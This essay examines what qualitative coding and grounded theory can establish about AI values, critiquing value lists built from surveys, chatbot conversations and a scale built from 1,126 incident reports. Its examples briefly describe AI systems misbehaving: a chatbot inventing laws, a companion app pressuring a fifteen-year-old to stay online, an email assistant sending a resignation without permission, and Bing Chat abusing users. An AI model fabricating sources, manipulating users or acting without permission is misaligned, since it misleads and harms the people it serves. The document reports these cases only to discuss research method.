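# What qualitative coding can and cannot establish about which values AI should hold

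## What qualitative coding is and what it is being asked to show

Qualitative coding is a way of analysing text in which a researcher attaches short labels to passages, sorts the labels into groups and looks for patterns among them. Sociologists, education researchers and health researchers use it on material such as interview transcripts, field notes, diaries and answers to open survey questions, usually to find out what a group of people does, thinks or says. More recently, researchers have used coding to draw up lists of "AI values", meaning roughly the considerations that a chatbot or other AI system follows, or ought to follow, when it answers people and acts for them. They label reports of AI failures, survey answers or conversations with chatbots, and end up with words like "honesty", "privacy" and "fairness".

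The phrase "or ought to follow" in that description passes over a large gap between which values are followed and which ought to be. An example of someone producing one of these words from scratch helps show where the gap arises.

### From a complaint to a value word

The complaint below is invented. A coder has split it into four pieces, roughly where the subject changes, and labeled each one.

| Passage | Code |
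|---|---|
| "I asked the chatbot how long my landlord has to return my deposit. It said thirty days, no ifs or buts, and quoted a law." | confident answer |
| "There is no such law." | invented source |
| "When I told it so, it apologised and quoted a different law, which doesn't exist either." | apology, then same error |
| "By then I'd already sent the landlord a nasty letter." | user acted on false answer |

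Each entry on the right is a code, a short label that a researcher attaches to a passage of text, describing what the passage is about. Saldaña, in *The Coding Manual for Qualitative Researchers* (2013), compares a code to the title of a book or film, which has to capture the main content in a few words. The passage can be as short as one word or as long as a page.

These four codes stay close to what the user wrote, but the coder still had choices. A colleague might have used the user's own words and written "no such law", or noted only the topic and written "housing". Saldaña gives a sharper example. An older man says that the country has no place for illegal immigrants and should send them back. One researcher, who wants to keep the man's own language, codes the remark "no place". Another, who is cataloguing the range of opinions in a city, writes "immigration issues". A third, who studies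 race critically, writes "xenophobia". The first two researchers record the man's words or his topic, while the third also judges what he said. Saldaña does not treat any of the three codes as a mistake: "Coding is not a precise science; it is primarily an interpretive act."

Suppose the coder reads two hundred complaints. The resulting codes include "invented source", "made-up quotation" and "claimed to have checked but hadn't". Because these are similar, the coder groups them into a category, a set of related codes that the researcher treats as one kind of thing, and names it "false statements given as fact". "User acted on false answer" goes into a separate category about consequences, along with the lost money and the missed deadlines.

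Categories often change during coding. In a study of how fourth- and fifth-grade children hurt one another, Saldaña began with two categories, physical oppression and verbal oppression. He added a third that combined them for cases such as a child pushing another out of a game while saying "You can't play with us". As more data came in and differences between boys and girls became clearer, he replaced all three with oppression through physical force and oppression through hurting others' feelings. The data still included pushing and name-calling, but his view of what mattered about them had changed.

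In the last step, the coder moves from chatbot behaviour to values. Looking at "false statements given as fact", the coder asks what was missing in these exchanges and writes "honesty". The user never used that word, and complained only that the chatbot had cited a law that doesn't exist. The coder supplied "honesty" as a virtue that would have prevented the fault. "Accuracy" and "competence" would also fit, as would "humility", since the chatbot stated the thirty days without qualification. The choice matters because a person who gives a wrong answer in good faith is mistaken, not dishonest. A coder who picks "honesty" has judged, perhaps without noticing, that a program that makes up a statute is dishonest rather than mistaken.

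Researchers don't all follow these steps in the same order. *Organisational support for employees with dyslexia*, a study of workplaces in South Africa, uses a common sequence: find the units of meaning, label them with codes of one to three words, group the codes into categories, and describe related categories with a broader theme. In research on AI values, the value word may not appear until the last step, as with the deposit complaint, but some researchers use value words as the codes themselves. They label a sentence from a survey "truthful" without first labelling it "invented source".

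Once two people are coding, or one person is coding for longer than a week, somebody has to write the rules down. The result is a codebook, the written list of codes with rules for applying them. For *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions* the researchers gave every code a label, a description, a note on where to use it, a note on where not to use it, and an example from the data. An entry for the deposit complaint might run as follows:

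- **Label:** invented source.
- **Description:** the chatbot cites something that does not exist.
- **Use for:** laws, studies, books, court cases and web pages that nobody can find because nobody wrote them.
- **Do not use for:** real sources that the chatbot misreports. Code those "misreported source".
- **Example:** "There is no such law."

Much of the work goes into the fourth line, because coders mostly disagree about where one code ends and a neighbouring one begins. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, tried its draft codebooks on a subset of the responses, looked for codes that overlapped, and rewrote the definitions before coding the rest.

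The labels in the table above came from reading the complaint. This is inductive coding, in which the coder creates labels while reading the data. In deductive coding, the researcher fixes the labels beforehand, usually taking them from an existing theory, and then looks for passages that fit. A deductive coder might start with a psychologist's list of basic human values, find "truthful" on it, and apply that label to the deposit complaint. The coding would then omit the detail that the chatbot apologised and did the same thing again, unless another code on the list covered it.

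On the other hand, a fixed list shows which values respondents don't mention. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded 1,500 survey answers with a codebook called ValueCompass, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The list included "forgiving" and "inner harmony", which no respondent mentioned. A purely inductive coder would have had no label for either value, and so no way of noticing that it was missing.

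Many researchers combine the two. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study began with one researcher coding 400 of the answers without a fixed list of codes. When they adopted ValueCompass, they added two codes of their own, for people who wanted (or didn't want) a chatbot to seem human or to seek a relationship with them, because these points kept coming up in the answers and the theory didn't cover them. *Innovations for an Aging Society through the Lens of Patent Data* also started from existing categories, taken from earlier literature, and added a new one whenever a recurring feature of the patents fitted none of them.

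### Four claims under one word

If a published list of AI values has "honesty" at the top, that entry could mean that harms from dishonest AI were reported, that the people studied say they want AI to be honest, that the model studied expresses honesty, or that AI should value honesty.

If the researcher worked from complaints like the one about the deposit, the evidence is recorded harms, meaning events that someone reported and that a database or researcher classed as harmful. Researchers built one value scale from 1,126 such incident reports. "Honesty" is then shorthand for something like "an AI system misled somebody in this many of the reported events". A sceptic can check this against the reports.

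If the list comes instead from a survey, its evidence is what people say they want from AI when asked. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale took their 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in 75 countries. Respondents had to imagine that they were instructing a language model how to behave, and describe in two to five sentences what it should be like. The researchers applied the code "truthful" to 49% of the answers and "honest" to 9%.

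Honesty and truthfulness are separate codes, so anyone who wants to know how many respondents asked for honesty must first decide whether truthfulness counts. One answer can receive both codes, so adding the two figures could count some respondents twice. The share who asked for at least one of the two is between 49% and 58%. Respondents coded under "truthful" also wanted different things. Some wanted sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted to hear unpopular views.

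"Honesty" can also describe what a model already does. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the answers called for interpretation more than fact, and used a language model to label the values in them, which produced 3,307 distinct values. These are expressed values, considerations that a model's output appears to rest on, whether or not it should. The researchers judge them from the responses and make no claim about properties inside the model. "Transparency" appeared in 17.4% of the conversations. The researchers also compared their findings with the aim of a "helpful, harmless, honest" assistant, which guides Claude's training, and placed "historical accuracy" and "epistemic humility" (roughly, being open about the limits of one's knowledge)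 under honesty.

In the deposit complaint, the chatbot cited two laws that don't exist, then admitted its error and apologised when the user objected. A coder looking for expressed values could properly label the admission "honesty". A coder looking for harms would give the same exchange the same label because of the false citations. Both coders would be following reasonable codebooks, and each would add one to the count for "honesty", the first because the chatbot seemed to show it and the second because it failed to.

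The remaining claim is that AI should be honest. Someone who says the chatbot ought to have told the user it didn't know is making this claim. The three claims about harms, wants and outputs are descriptive, meaning they are about what happened, what people said, or what a model produced. The claim that AI should hold a value is normative, meaning it is about what ought to be so. If a second team reads the same 1,500 survey answers and finds that 30% asked for truthfulness, then somebody has miscounted or the two codebooks differ, and with some patience the teams can find out which. A disagreement over a normative claim can remain even after everyone agrees on the figures. Two people may accept the 49% and still disagree about what a chatbot should say to a user who wants its opinion of her first novel, which went to the printer yesterday. One thinks it should mention the dull middle chapters,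 while the other thinks honesty matters less here than kindness.

Descriptive findings about values are often findings about normative statements. If a respondent writes that AI should always tell the truth, she makes a normative claim, but the researcher who records that she wrote it makes a descriptive one, which stays true even if the respondent is wrong. Similarly, Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration, but the finding that Claude's answers display such considerations 17.4% of the time, or any other share, is descriptive. The word "should" can therefore appear throughout the data and the codebook even when the researchers make no claim about what AI should do.

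Some researchers keep the questions apart. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They scored, as a separate normative question, whether each paper holds that AI should follow human values. They also found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe "values".

### Why developers need an answer

Training a chatbot favours some answers over others, so its developer chooses values for it even without writing any down. Several developers do write them down. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as resting on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and transparent, supporting people's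 agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty here covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

Why choose these five, and why draw their boundaries this way? Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks that few people would object to any of them, but that they frequently conflict, so the document is really about trade-offs. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI cut back earlier versions' sections on loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring its style guidance, and denies that loving humanity is a matter of style.

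A developer facing a dispute like that needs a basis for its choice, preferably something better than the drafter's taste. That need is a large part of why coded lists appeal. They draw on thousands of reports, answers or conversations from outside the drafting room, and anyone with access to the texts and the codebook can check the labels. On the love of humanity, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that a minority of the respondents who wanted a friendly or helpful AI asked for a "loving" one, or for one with a love for the world. Incident databases are presumably less useful on this question, since people rarely file reports about a chatbot's lack of love for humanity.

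## Grounded theory and whether its categories come from the data

Even when a list of values is coded from texts the drafter didn't write, its categories may come from the coders rather than the texts. The list then replaces the drafter's taste with the coders'. Grounded theorists have claimed most firmly to avoid this problem. Grounded theory builds a theory from data through repeated coding, comparison and further sampling. In its original form, the researcher lets categories emerge from the material and keeps existing theories at a distance.

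Grounded theory began with two American sociologists, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who were studying how hospital staff treat dying patients. In the sociology of the 1960s, some people wrote grand theories and others tested them. Glaser and Strauss thought that fieldworkers ended up forcing what they saw into concepts that theorists had devised away from the field. *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967) proposed developing theory from the fieldwork instead. It promised that the resulting theory would fit real situations, make sense to lay people, and supply predictions and explanations.

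### How remarks about dying patients became a theory

Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, explains the procedure with an example from hospital wards. Nurses made remarks such as "He was so young" and "She had a full life" about dying patients. Glaser and Strauss put these remarks into a category they called "social loss", meaning how great a loss the nurse thought the death would be to the patient's family, occupation or society.

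Glaser's basic rule, called constant comparison, is to compare each new incident with earlier ones in the same category, including those from other wards and hospitals. Its purpose is to find out how the category works, whereas counting the remarks would only show what nurses talk about. The two sociologists compared the remarks and noticed that nurses rated some patients as a high loss and others as a low one, and that high-loss patients tended to get better care. Nurses could see a patient's age, ethnic group and social class straight away but learned about education, job and marriage later, so their estimates changed as they got to know the patient.

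Glaser says that after coding three or four incidents in one category, the analyst starts having ideas about it and can't concentrate on the next incident. His second rule is to stop coding and write the ideas down in a memo, for as long as it takes. An analyst might spend hours on one page and then code twenty pages in half an hour. The memos later supply the content of the finished paper. In this case, its section titles included "calculating social loss" and "the patient's social loss story".

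The analyst also uses theoretical sampling, choosing the next cases to fill in or test the theory that has emerged so far. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give the example of a researcher who notices that nurses' work varies in intensity. The researcher might then go to an intensive care unit, and after that to nurses who visit patients at home, to find out what makes the work more or less intense. Corbin and Strauss want the cases to cover a good range of the concept, here intensity, and don't aim to generalise to a population such as nurses.

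Data collection and analysis therefore have to alternate, which is awkward for anyone working from a finished archive, such as the 1,126 AI incident reports behind one value scale. Corbin and Strauss accept documents, newspapers and letters as data, and *What are grounded theories made of* argues for using survey questionnaires too. Glaser allows theoretical sampling within material already collected. But the analyst can't ask the person who filed a report what happened next, and Glaser warns that putting a theory together may take more contrivance when data are sparse and no more are available.

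Researchers stop at saturation, when they judge that new data add no new categories. Glaser applied the idea to single categories. Once he and Strauss had established that nurses start from a patient's age when they estimate social loss, they stopped coding further remarks about age, because these added bulk without adding to the theory. They did code the case of an 85-year-old woman whom the nurses considered a great loss. Her "wonderful personality" had outweighed her age, so the theory had to cover this exception.

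An analyst who skips incidents can't count them afterwards. Glaser acknowledges in a note that anyone who also wants counts must code every incident. A researcher using grounded theory therefore can't report percentages like those Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give for "truthful" without doing extra coding.

Grounded theory is supposed to produce an explanation of a social process. In one such explanation, nurses estimate how great a loss a patient's death would be, revise the estimate as they learn more, and build a story about the patient. A patient whose death would be a great loss, such as a mother with two children, threatens their professional composure. They protect it by telling one another that the patient would be better off dead, since survival would have meant brain damage or unbearable pain. A list of the topics in the nurses' conversation would include age, children, jobs and pain,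 but would not show how they are connected.

Corbin and Strauss use "category" in a narrower sense than usual and distinguish it strictly from a heading. In their example, people with a chronic illness pace their activities, rest, medicate themselves and watch their diet. An analyst can group these under the heading "self strategies for controlling illness", but the heading becomes a category only when the analyst has worked out when people use such strategies, how much knowledge they need and what results from using them. Corbin and Strauss also exclude everyday words such as "uncertainty" unless the researcher has put them to some technical use. By that standard, "honesty" at the top of a list of AI values is normally just a heading.

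Much published work is called grounded theory without meeting the standard. Suddaby (2006) reviewed manuscripts for a management journal and found authors using the term to describe correlations, word counts and pure introspection. In *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, Glaser complains of "cherry picking" by researchers who adopt his vocabulary and a few of his steps but produce themes instead of the conceptual theory he wanted. So when a study of AI values is described as grounded theory, it's worth checking whether the researchers wrote memos, did further sampling and explained something.

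### Glaser against Strauss

By 1990 Strauss was working with Juliet Corbin, a nursing researcher, and they had divided coding into three kinds.

- **Open coding** breaks the data up and labels the pieces. An analyst watches nurses soothe patients, calls this "comfort work", and notes that it comes in several types and can be brief or long.
- **Axial coding** relates a category to its subcategories. The analyst asks about comfort work under four headings: the conditions that gave rise to it, the context, the strategies or interactions through which it happened, and the consequences. Corbin and Strauss call these headings the "coding paradigm".
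- **Selective coding** comes late in the study and ties all the categories to one core category, which stands for what the whole study is about.

Glaser objected to the middle step. In *Basics of Grounded Theory Analysis: Emergence vs. Forcing* (1992), he argued that Strauss and Corbin were forcing data into a frame instead of letting the categories emerge. An analyst who looks for conditions, strategies and consequences in every passage will find them, and the theory will be about people acting strategically under conditions, whatever the data were like.

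The complaint about the tenant's deposit shows what he was worried about. The coder can write under "conditions" that the user didn't know the law, and under "consequences" that the user sent the landlord a nasty letter. The chatbot's behaviour then has to go under "strategies or interactions". If the coder writes "gave a confident answer to satisfy the user" there, the coder has given the chatbot a purpose that isn't in the complaint, because the heading needed an entry.

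Corbin and Strauss partly address this by treating every relationship the analyst proposes during axial coding as provisional until the data repeatedly support it. Suppose the analyst thinks that nurses respond to cancer patients' pain with touch and soothing talk as well as medication, and then sees a nurse who doesn't. The analyst has to find out why and revise the hypothesis, or drop it. This guards against wrong answers to the four questions, but it doesn't test whether they were the right questions to ask.

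Glaser's approach also uses frames. His *Theoretical Sensitivity* (1978) offers analysts a set to choose from, including one built on causes, contexts and consequences. His quarrel with Strauss is therefore largely about whether everyone should have to use the same one. In the 1965 paper, he also says that analysts take some categories from the people they study and construct others themselves. Nurses talked about losing their "composure", for example, whereas "social loss" was the analysts' term. According to Glaser, the borrowed categories tend to name the behaviour that needs explaining, and the constructed ones tend to explain it. If that's right, the most important part of a grounded theory, its explanation, comes largely from the analyst.

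### Six reports and two coders

A small test can help show how much the categories depend on the data. Two coders read the six invented reports below without a list of codes and sort them by what seems to matter most. One coder has spent ten years testing software, and the other ten years helping people claim welfare benefits.

| Report | Software tester | Benefits adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits office's chatbot tells a widow that she has missed the deadline. She hasn't, but she gives up on her claim. | wrong output | someone else's system |
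| A hiring program rejects a woman for a three-year gap in her CV, as the employer set it up to do. | bad specification | someone else's system |
| A companion app tells a boy of fifteen that it will be sad if he logs off. He stays up until four. | bad specification | the user's own system |
| A hospital's dictation program adds a drug to a man's notes that his doctor never mentioned. | wrong output | someone else's system |
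| A shop's camera matches a customer to a known thief. She is somebody else, but the guards throw her out. | wrong output | someone else's system |
| An email assistant sends a woman's half-written resignation to her boss. | acted without permission | the user's own system |

The tester has grouped the reports by how the machine failed. The adviser has grouped them by whether the person chose the machine or an institution chose it for them, since people who didn't choose it usually can't switch it off. Both sets of categories cover all six reports, and neither coder has misread any of them.

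If the two turn their categories into values, they get different lists. The tester's list includes "accuracy" and "respect for permissions". The adviser's includes "a right of appeal", for the people subject to an institution's system, and "loyalty", for the boy and the woman whose own software failed them. The adviser's list doesn't include "accuracy", although half of the reports involve a false statement or a false match.

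More reports probably won't make the tester and the adviser agree. Suppose a seventh report describes a bank's fraud program wrongly freezing a nurse's account the night before her rent is due. The tester files it under "wrong output" and the adviser under "someone else's system", and each concludes that it adds nothing new. This could continue for hundreds of reports, and both could announce saturation. Saturation means that one set of categories has stopped growing, but another set might have done just as well. The person who announces saturation also drew up the categories. Glaser himself describes it as a practical advantage that, as a theory starts to work, the analyst "becomes committed to it" and cuts down the list of things to look for.

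Theoretical sampling may even widen the differences between the coders. The tester will want more false matches, perhaps from airports, to find out what causes them. The adviser will want to meet people who got an institution's decision reversed. After a year, each would have different data, collected to develop their own categories.

The reports do limit how a coder can reasonably categorize them. The resignation email can't go under "wrong output", because the woman had written those words. A category called "stolen data" would stay empty. But whether there are six reports or six thousand, they can rule out many categories and still leave several good sets to choose from.

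The founders of grounded theory allowed for some disagreement between analysts, even though they described categories as emerging from the data. Glaser says his method isn't designed to guarantee that two analysts with the same data get the same results, and he thinks some vagueness helps creativity. Corbin and Strauss expect a second researcher to arrive at the same general scheme only if the two share a theoretical perspective, which the tester and the adviser don't. They also quote a colleague, Adele Clarke, who read a draft of their paper and pointed out that an analyst often ends up with several schemes that could tie everything together. She asked how to choose between them. They reply that enough coding usually makes the choice clear, but that sometimes it doesn't, even for experienced researchers.

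### "Ground", "discovery" and "theory"

The best-known attack on grounded theory is *Reinventing grounded theory* (2006), in which the British education researchers Thomas and James object to the words "ground", "discovery" and "theory". They think grounded theory's faults are too deep for a revised version to fix.

Thomas and James deny that researchers can get beneath their own interpretations to the solid "ground" that grounded theory's name suggests. They imagine a transcript in which a child approaches the teacher with her book, and the teacher shouts "No!" and pushes her out of the door. A researcher could hardly read this without forming a view on whether the teacher acted reasonably. Glaser once recommended entering the field in a state of "abstract wonderment", which they consider impossible for anyone who has lived among people. They also cite Alvesson and Sköldberg's critique of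 an example in one of Strauss's textbooks, where he codes notes on a nurse in a cardiac recovery unit. Strauss's codes cover how much autonomy the nurse has in her tasks but leave out gender, and the only person with strong emotions in the account is the unconscious patient.

This seems right to me as an argument against neutral coding, and the six reports point the same way.

 They don't show that the data count for nothing.

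Thomas and James distinguish discovering something that already exists, as astronomers discovered the moons of Jupiter, from inventing something, as Bell invented the telephone. They argue that categories are invented. The contrast is too sharp, though, because people can use an invention to discover facts. Governments invented poverty lines, and statisticians then found out how many people live below them. Similarly, Glaser and Strauss invented the category "social loss", but whether nurses give more attention to some dying patients than to others doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

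Thomas and James complain that the word "theory" covers two different things. A person who says "I have a theory why my geraniums are dying" has noticed a pattern and made a guess. A scientific theory explains and predicts, and takes much more work to develop. For example, when doctors found a certain bacterium in patients with stomach ulcers, it might have caused the ulcers, or it might have moved in after the ulcers had weakened the patients. Researchers had to do more work to find out which. Thomas and James think that grounded theorists make guesses of the first kind but claim the authority of scientific theory.

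That's a fair criticism of the 1967 book, which promises predictions, but less fair to Glaser's 1965 paper, which says the method only suggests hypotheses and leaves the testing to more rigorous and usually quantitative research. Corbin and Strauss claim more. They want the researcher to keep revising each hypothesis until it holds for all the evidence gathered. But a hypothesis adjusted after every exception will fit the cases so far whether or not it's true. Thomas and James mention Ptolemy, whose earth-centred model of the planets gave accurate predictions after enough adjustments.

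### Charmaz's concession

Kathy Charmaz, a sociologist who had studied with both founders, gave up the claim that categories already exist in the data. In *Constructing Grounded Theory*, she holds that researchers construct their theories through their own involvement with the people and places they study. In this constructivist version, the researcher still codes, compares, writes memos and samples further, but presents the outcome as an interpretation. Thomas and James quote her earlier remark that the "myth of silent authorship is false but reassuring".

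They welcome this but ask why she still calls it grounded theory, and what the procedures add to looking at the material again, talking it over with friends and thinking hard. Fiona James argues in *Where are the Grounds for Grounded Theory?* that the constructivist version's analytic practices still rest on the old assumption that meanings have a fixed essence. Nelson, who used grounded theory for a doctorate in education, concedes in *Navigating grounded theory* that its "purist" forms are hard to defend against such objections.

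The procedures add something modest to thinking hard, because people who think hard about something don't usually keep a dated record of where each idea came from or look for the 85-year-old woman who doesn't fit the pattern. If the benefits adviser writes a memo saying that she separated the reports by who chose the system because her clients never get to choose, a reader can see the assumption and try coding the reports without it. Charmaz's version gives the adviser a reason to write that memo, though it can't make her neutral.

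### Starting from a theory

If researchers can't set their theories aside, perhaps they should state them openly from the start. Michael Burawoy, in *The Extended Case Method* (1998), recommends that they begin with their "favorite theory", look in the field for things that contradict it, and rebuild the theory to account for what they find. Antoine (2026), in *De Manchester à Chicago*, says that grounded theorists end their research with a theory, while Burawoy uses one to start his questioning.

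Burawoy's example is his study of the copper mines in Zambia, which he began in 1968, four years after independence. Government figures showed Zambians moving into jobs that white expatriates had held. Working in the industry's personnel research unit, he saw how the companies kept to the old rule that no black person should have authority over a white one. When a Zambian became mine captain, the companies moved the white captain up to a new post, where he kept many of his powers. To explain why a nationalist government tolerated this, Burawoy looked beyond the mines to the interests of the new ruling elite, the unions and the companies, and drew on Frantz Fanon's theory of what happens after colonial rule.

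He thinks grounded theorists would have trouble getting this far because they strip away the historical setting to make cases comparable. In the case of the woman whom the hiring program rejected, a researcher who works as he does would want to know why employers buy such programs and who gains from it. Corbin and Strauss wouldn't fully accept this criticism, since they tell researchers to bring in economic conditions, political trends and cultural values, and to show exactly how these affect what people do. But to follow that advice, an analyst needs some idea of how economies work, which she won't get from the interviews.

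Burawoy acknowledges that a researcher who starts from a theory, as he did, may oversimplify a complicated situation to fit it and leave out voices that the theory doesn't accommodate. In retrospect, he says he underestimated international forces, including the effect of falling copper prices on a country that depended on copper. Those forces were outside the class analysis he had brought with him.

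In *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, Timmermans and Tavory (2012) want researchers to start with many theories rather than a single favourite, and to commit to none. They object to grounded theory on logical grounds. A researcher who has seen that every observed A is C can conclude by induction that all A are C, but must already have the ideas of A and C, which no number of observations can supply. They also find the founders' advice contradictory, since Glaser and Strauss tell researchers "literally to ignore the literature of theory and fact" at first, yet expect them to have the theoretical sensitivity that comes from knowing a lot of theory.

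In place of induction they put abduction, which means inferring the best explanation of a surprising finding. They take the idea from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who gave it this form:

1. The surprising fact C is observed.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion is only a suspicion, which the researcher still has to test. A fact can only surprise somebody who expected something else, so a researcher who knows no theories will be surprised less often.

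One of their examples is Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Vaughan had a theory of misconduct in organisations and expected to find managers breaking safety rules under pressure. She examined the three most controversial apparent violations closely and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. This led her to a different explanation, in which engineers and managers had gradually come to accept risks they would once have thought abnormal.

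The other example is Timmermans's own research in emergency departments. Officially, how hard staff try to revive a patient depends on vital signs. But he saw staff give up on some patients quickly and carry on with others who were plainly dead. He coded his notes in the grounded theory manner and found many differences between cases, but no principle behind them. He found the principle while reading a 1967 book by David Sudnow, who had argued that hospital staff treat the dying according to their "social worth". Timmermans went back to his notes with this in mind and found that staff tried harder for patients who were young, or whom they knew or identified with.

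These are two successes, and one author chose his own, so they don't establish how often abduction works. But in the second, a careful coder had all the data in front of him and couldn't see the pattern until he had read somebody else's theory. That case also gives Glaser and Strauss some support. Sudnow's "social worth" is very close to the "social loss" they had described a few years earlier, and Timmermans saw something similar about thirty years later. He knew what to look for, so his finding isn't independent of Sudnow's, but the staff's behaviour could have failed to fit Sudnow's concept.

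### What the method is still good for

Timmermans and Tavory reject induction but keep most of grounded theory's routine. Detailed notes, line-by-line coding and memos make researchers go back to things they thought they had understood. Timmermans began writing down exactly what staff said during resuscitations, and found that they joked, discussed television and planned their weekends. When relatives came in, the tone changed completely, and staff encouraged them to touch the patient and say goodbye. Few patients survived, yet the staff were usually satisfied with their work. He concluded that much of the effort served to make a sudden death less sudden for the family. A researcher who designed a questionnaire around the official purpose, saving lives, would probably not have asked about that.

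Grounded theory can produce categories and hypotheses that outsiders had missed, and other people can then test them. For example, Glaser draws from his own theory the hypothesis that patients whom nurses consider a high social loss will tend to get more attention than those they consider a low one. A researcher could test this by timing how long nurses spend with each patient. The hypothesis is also about values, since it describes whose lives the nurses treated as mattering more. Glaser doesn't say that the nurses were right to do so, and a hospital manager might well use his paper to make them stop.

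## A scale of AI values built from 1,126 incident reports

In January 2026, researchers published the GenAI Value Safety Scale, which they developed by applying grounded theory to reports of harm from generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). Each AI company follows its own safety standards, and the researchers wanted a common set of values that would work across countries. They built the scale in five steps.

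1. They drew up a list of more than two dozen risks from governance documents and research papers, and arranged it by stages in an AI system's life, from its training data to its effects on society.
2. Guided by this list, they went through news reports, public incident databases, regulators' disclosures and documented academic and industry cases, and kept 1,126 incidents.
3. Four coders worked through three quarters of the incidents. They ended up with 31 "initial concepts", which are codes in all but name, and grouped these into 12 value categories and the categories into three layers.
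4. The researchers checked the remaining quarter for incidents that needed a new category, and found none.
5. They wrote 266 test cases based on the categories and used some of them to score chatbots.

The bottom layer, "Baseline Human Safety", includes deaths, child abuse and help with cybercrime. The next layer, "Universal Alignment and Integrity", includes discrimination, fraud and false information. The top layer, "Contextual and Pluralistic Values", covers culture, religion and politics.

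Most of the 12 "value categories" are names of harms. A coder would put the complaint about the tenant's deposit under "Misinformation and Factual Hallucinations" (hallucinations are falsehoods a model makes up) without having to decide whether the chatbot had lacked honesty, accuracy or humility. Anyone using the scale still has to work out which value each harm involves.

### Two wrong answers, two layers

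The researchers give an example incident for each of the 31 concepts, so readers can follow individual cases up through the scale. In one, a 60-year-old man developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT. The coders labelled this "Lethal Hallucinations in High-Stakes Domains" and put it in the category "Life Safety and Physical Harm", in the bottom layer.

In another incident, a Brazilian judge used ChatGPT to write a judgment that contained several legal errors. The coders labelled this "Factual Hallucinations in High-Stakes Domains". That label went into "Misinformation and Factual Hallucinations", in the middle layer.

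In both cases somebody relied on false information from the same chatbot about something important. A coder who sorted incidents by what the chatbot did, as the software tester did with the six invented reports, would have kept these two cases together. These coders separated them by the kind of harm that followed, or might have followed, since the incident statement describes the man falling ill but doesn't mention his death. But a wrong judgment can also ruin somebody's life. The coders also sort by behaviour elsewhere, for example by labelling Bing Chat's verbal abuse of its users "Aggressive Interaction Style".

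Other labels pass judgement on what they describe, as "xenophobia" does in Saldaña's example. An educational device from the Chinese company iFlytek produced an article that called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". The coders labelled this "Improper Deconstruction of Cultural Figures". Another coder might have written "criticism of a politician", and a third might have questioned whether the article did any harm.

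At least one label looks like a plain mistake. Some food delivery merchants used AI to make glossy pictures of dining rooms they didn't have. The researchers give this as their example of "Fictitious Sources and Fabricated Citations", although it involves no source or citation. It would fit better under fraud, since it was the merchants who deceived people.

When the four coders disagreed, they discussed the case until they agreed on a label. This is common practice and can catch errors, but the researchers don't report how often the coders agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell whether errors like the one with the merchants' pictures are rare. MIT does measure agreement for its incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify incidents. It reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

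### The list that came before the coding

The researchers describe their coding as inductive, but they had already used the risk list to decide which incidents to keep and to label each one with a risk type. The table shows the 12 categories next to the nearest entries on that list.

| Layer | Value category | Nearest entry on the earlier risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Life safety and physical harm | Physical and mental harm |
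| Baseline | Minor exploitation and illegal sexual content | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual content |
| Baseline | Violence, hate and extremism | Violence advocacy; inter-group hatred |
| Baseline | Cybercrime assistance and illegal information exposure | Harmful instructions |
| Universal | Bias, discrimination and unfairness | Stereotyping and bias; algorithmic discrimination |
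| Universal | Disinformation, fraud and identity manipulation | Identity impersonation and fraud |
| Universal | Misinformation and factual hallucinations | Disinformation and hallucinations |
| Universal | Copyright infringement and data leakage | Intellectual property infringement; data privacy violation |
| Universal | Social appropriateness and low-value output | Cultural taboos and boundary violations (in part) |
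| Universal | Identity hallucinations and improper interaction | Loss of human agency (in part) |
| Contextual | Cultural, historical and religious sensitivities | Cultural taboos and boundary violations |
| Contextual | Political leanings, ideology and biased guidance | Political and institutional manipulation (in part) |

Most of the categories were on the list in some form before anyone coded an incident. This doesn't prove that the coders copied them. People do use AI to make sexual images of children, and coders who had never seen the list would surely have had a category for it. But with this design, we can't separate what the coders found in the incidents from what was there because of the list. The researchers could have tested this by giving a second team incidents collected without the list.

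The incidents did have some influence on the categories. The risk list puts deliberate fakes and honest errors together under "Disinformation and Hallucinations", but the coders split them into two categories. Some risks on the list have no matching category, including "Transparency Deficiency", which means that nobody can work out how a model reached its answer. This is probably because opacity seldom makes the news by itself. A newspaper might report that a program turned down a loan applicant and mention only briefly that nobody can explain why.

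The researchers' questions also shaped the outcome. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) is a thematic analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents. Its categories cover causes, responsible parties, impacts and how each incident came to light. Its researchers wanted to help prevent incidents, so they needed to know who was at fault.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is more open about its starting point. The group, which included Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, drew on existing taxonomies as well as documented incidents. They revised their categories with experts and then had crowdworkers apply them to examples. They don't claim that the categories emerged from the data, but they did test whether strangers could use them.

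### What the held-back quarter shows

The saturation test is better than most. Researchers often just say that they have stopped finding anything new, but here a quarter of the 1,126 incidents, about 281, required no new category.

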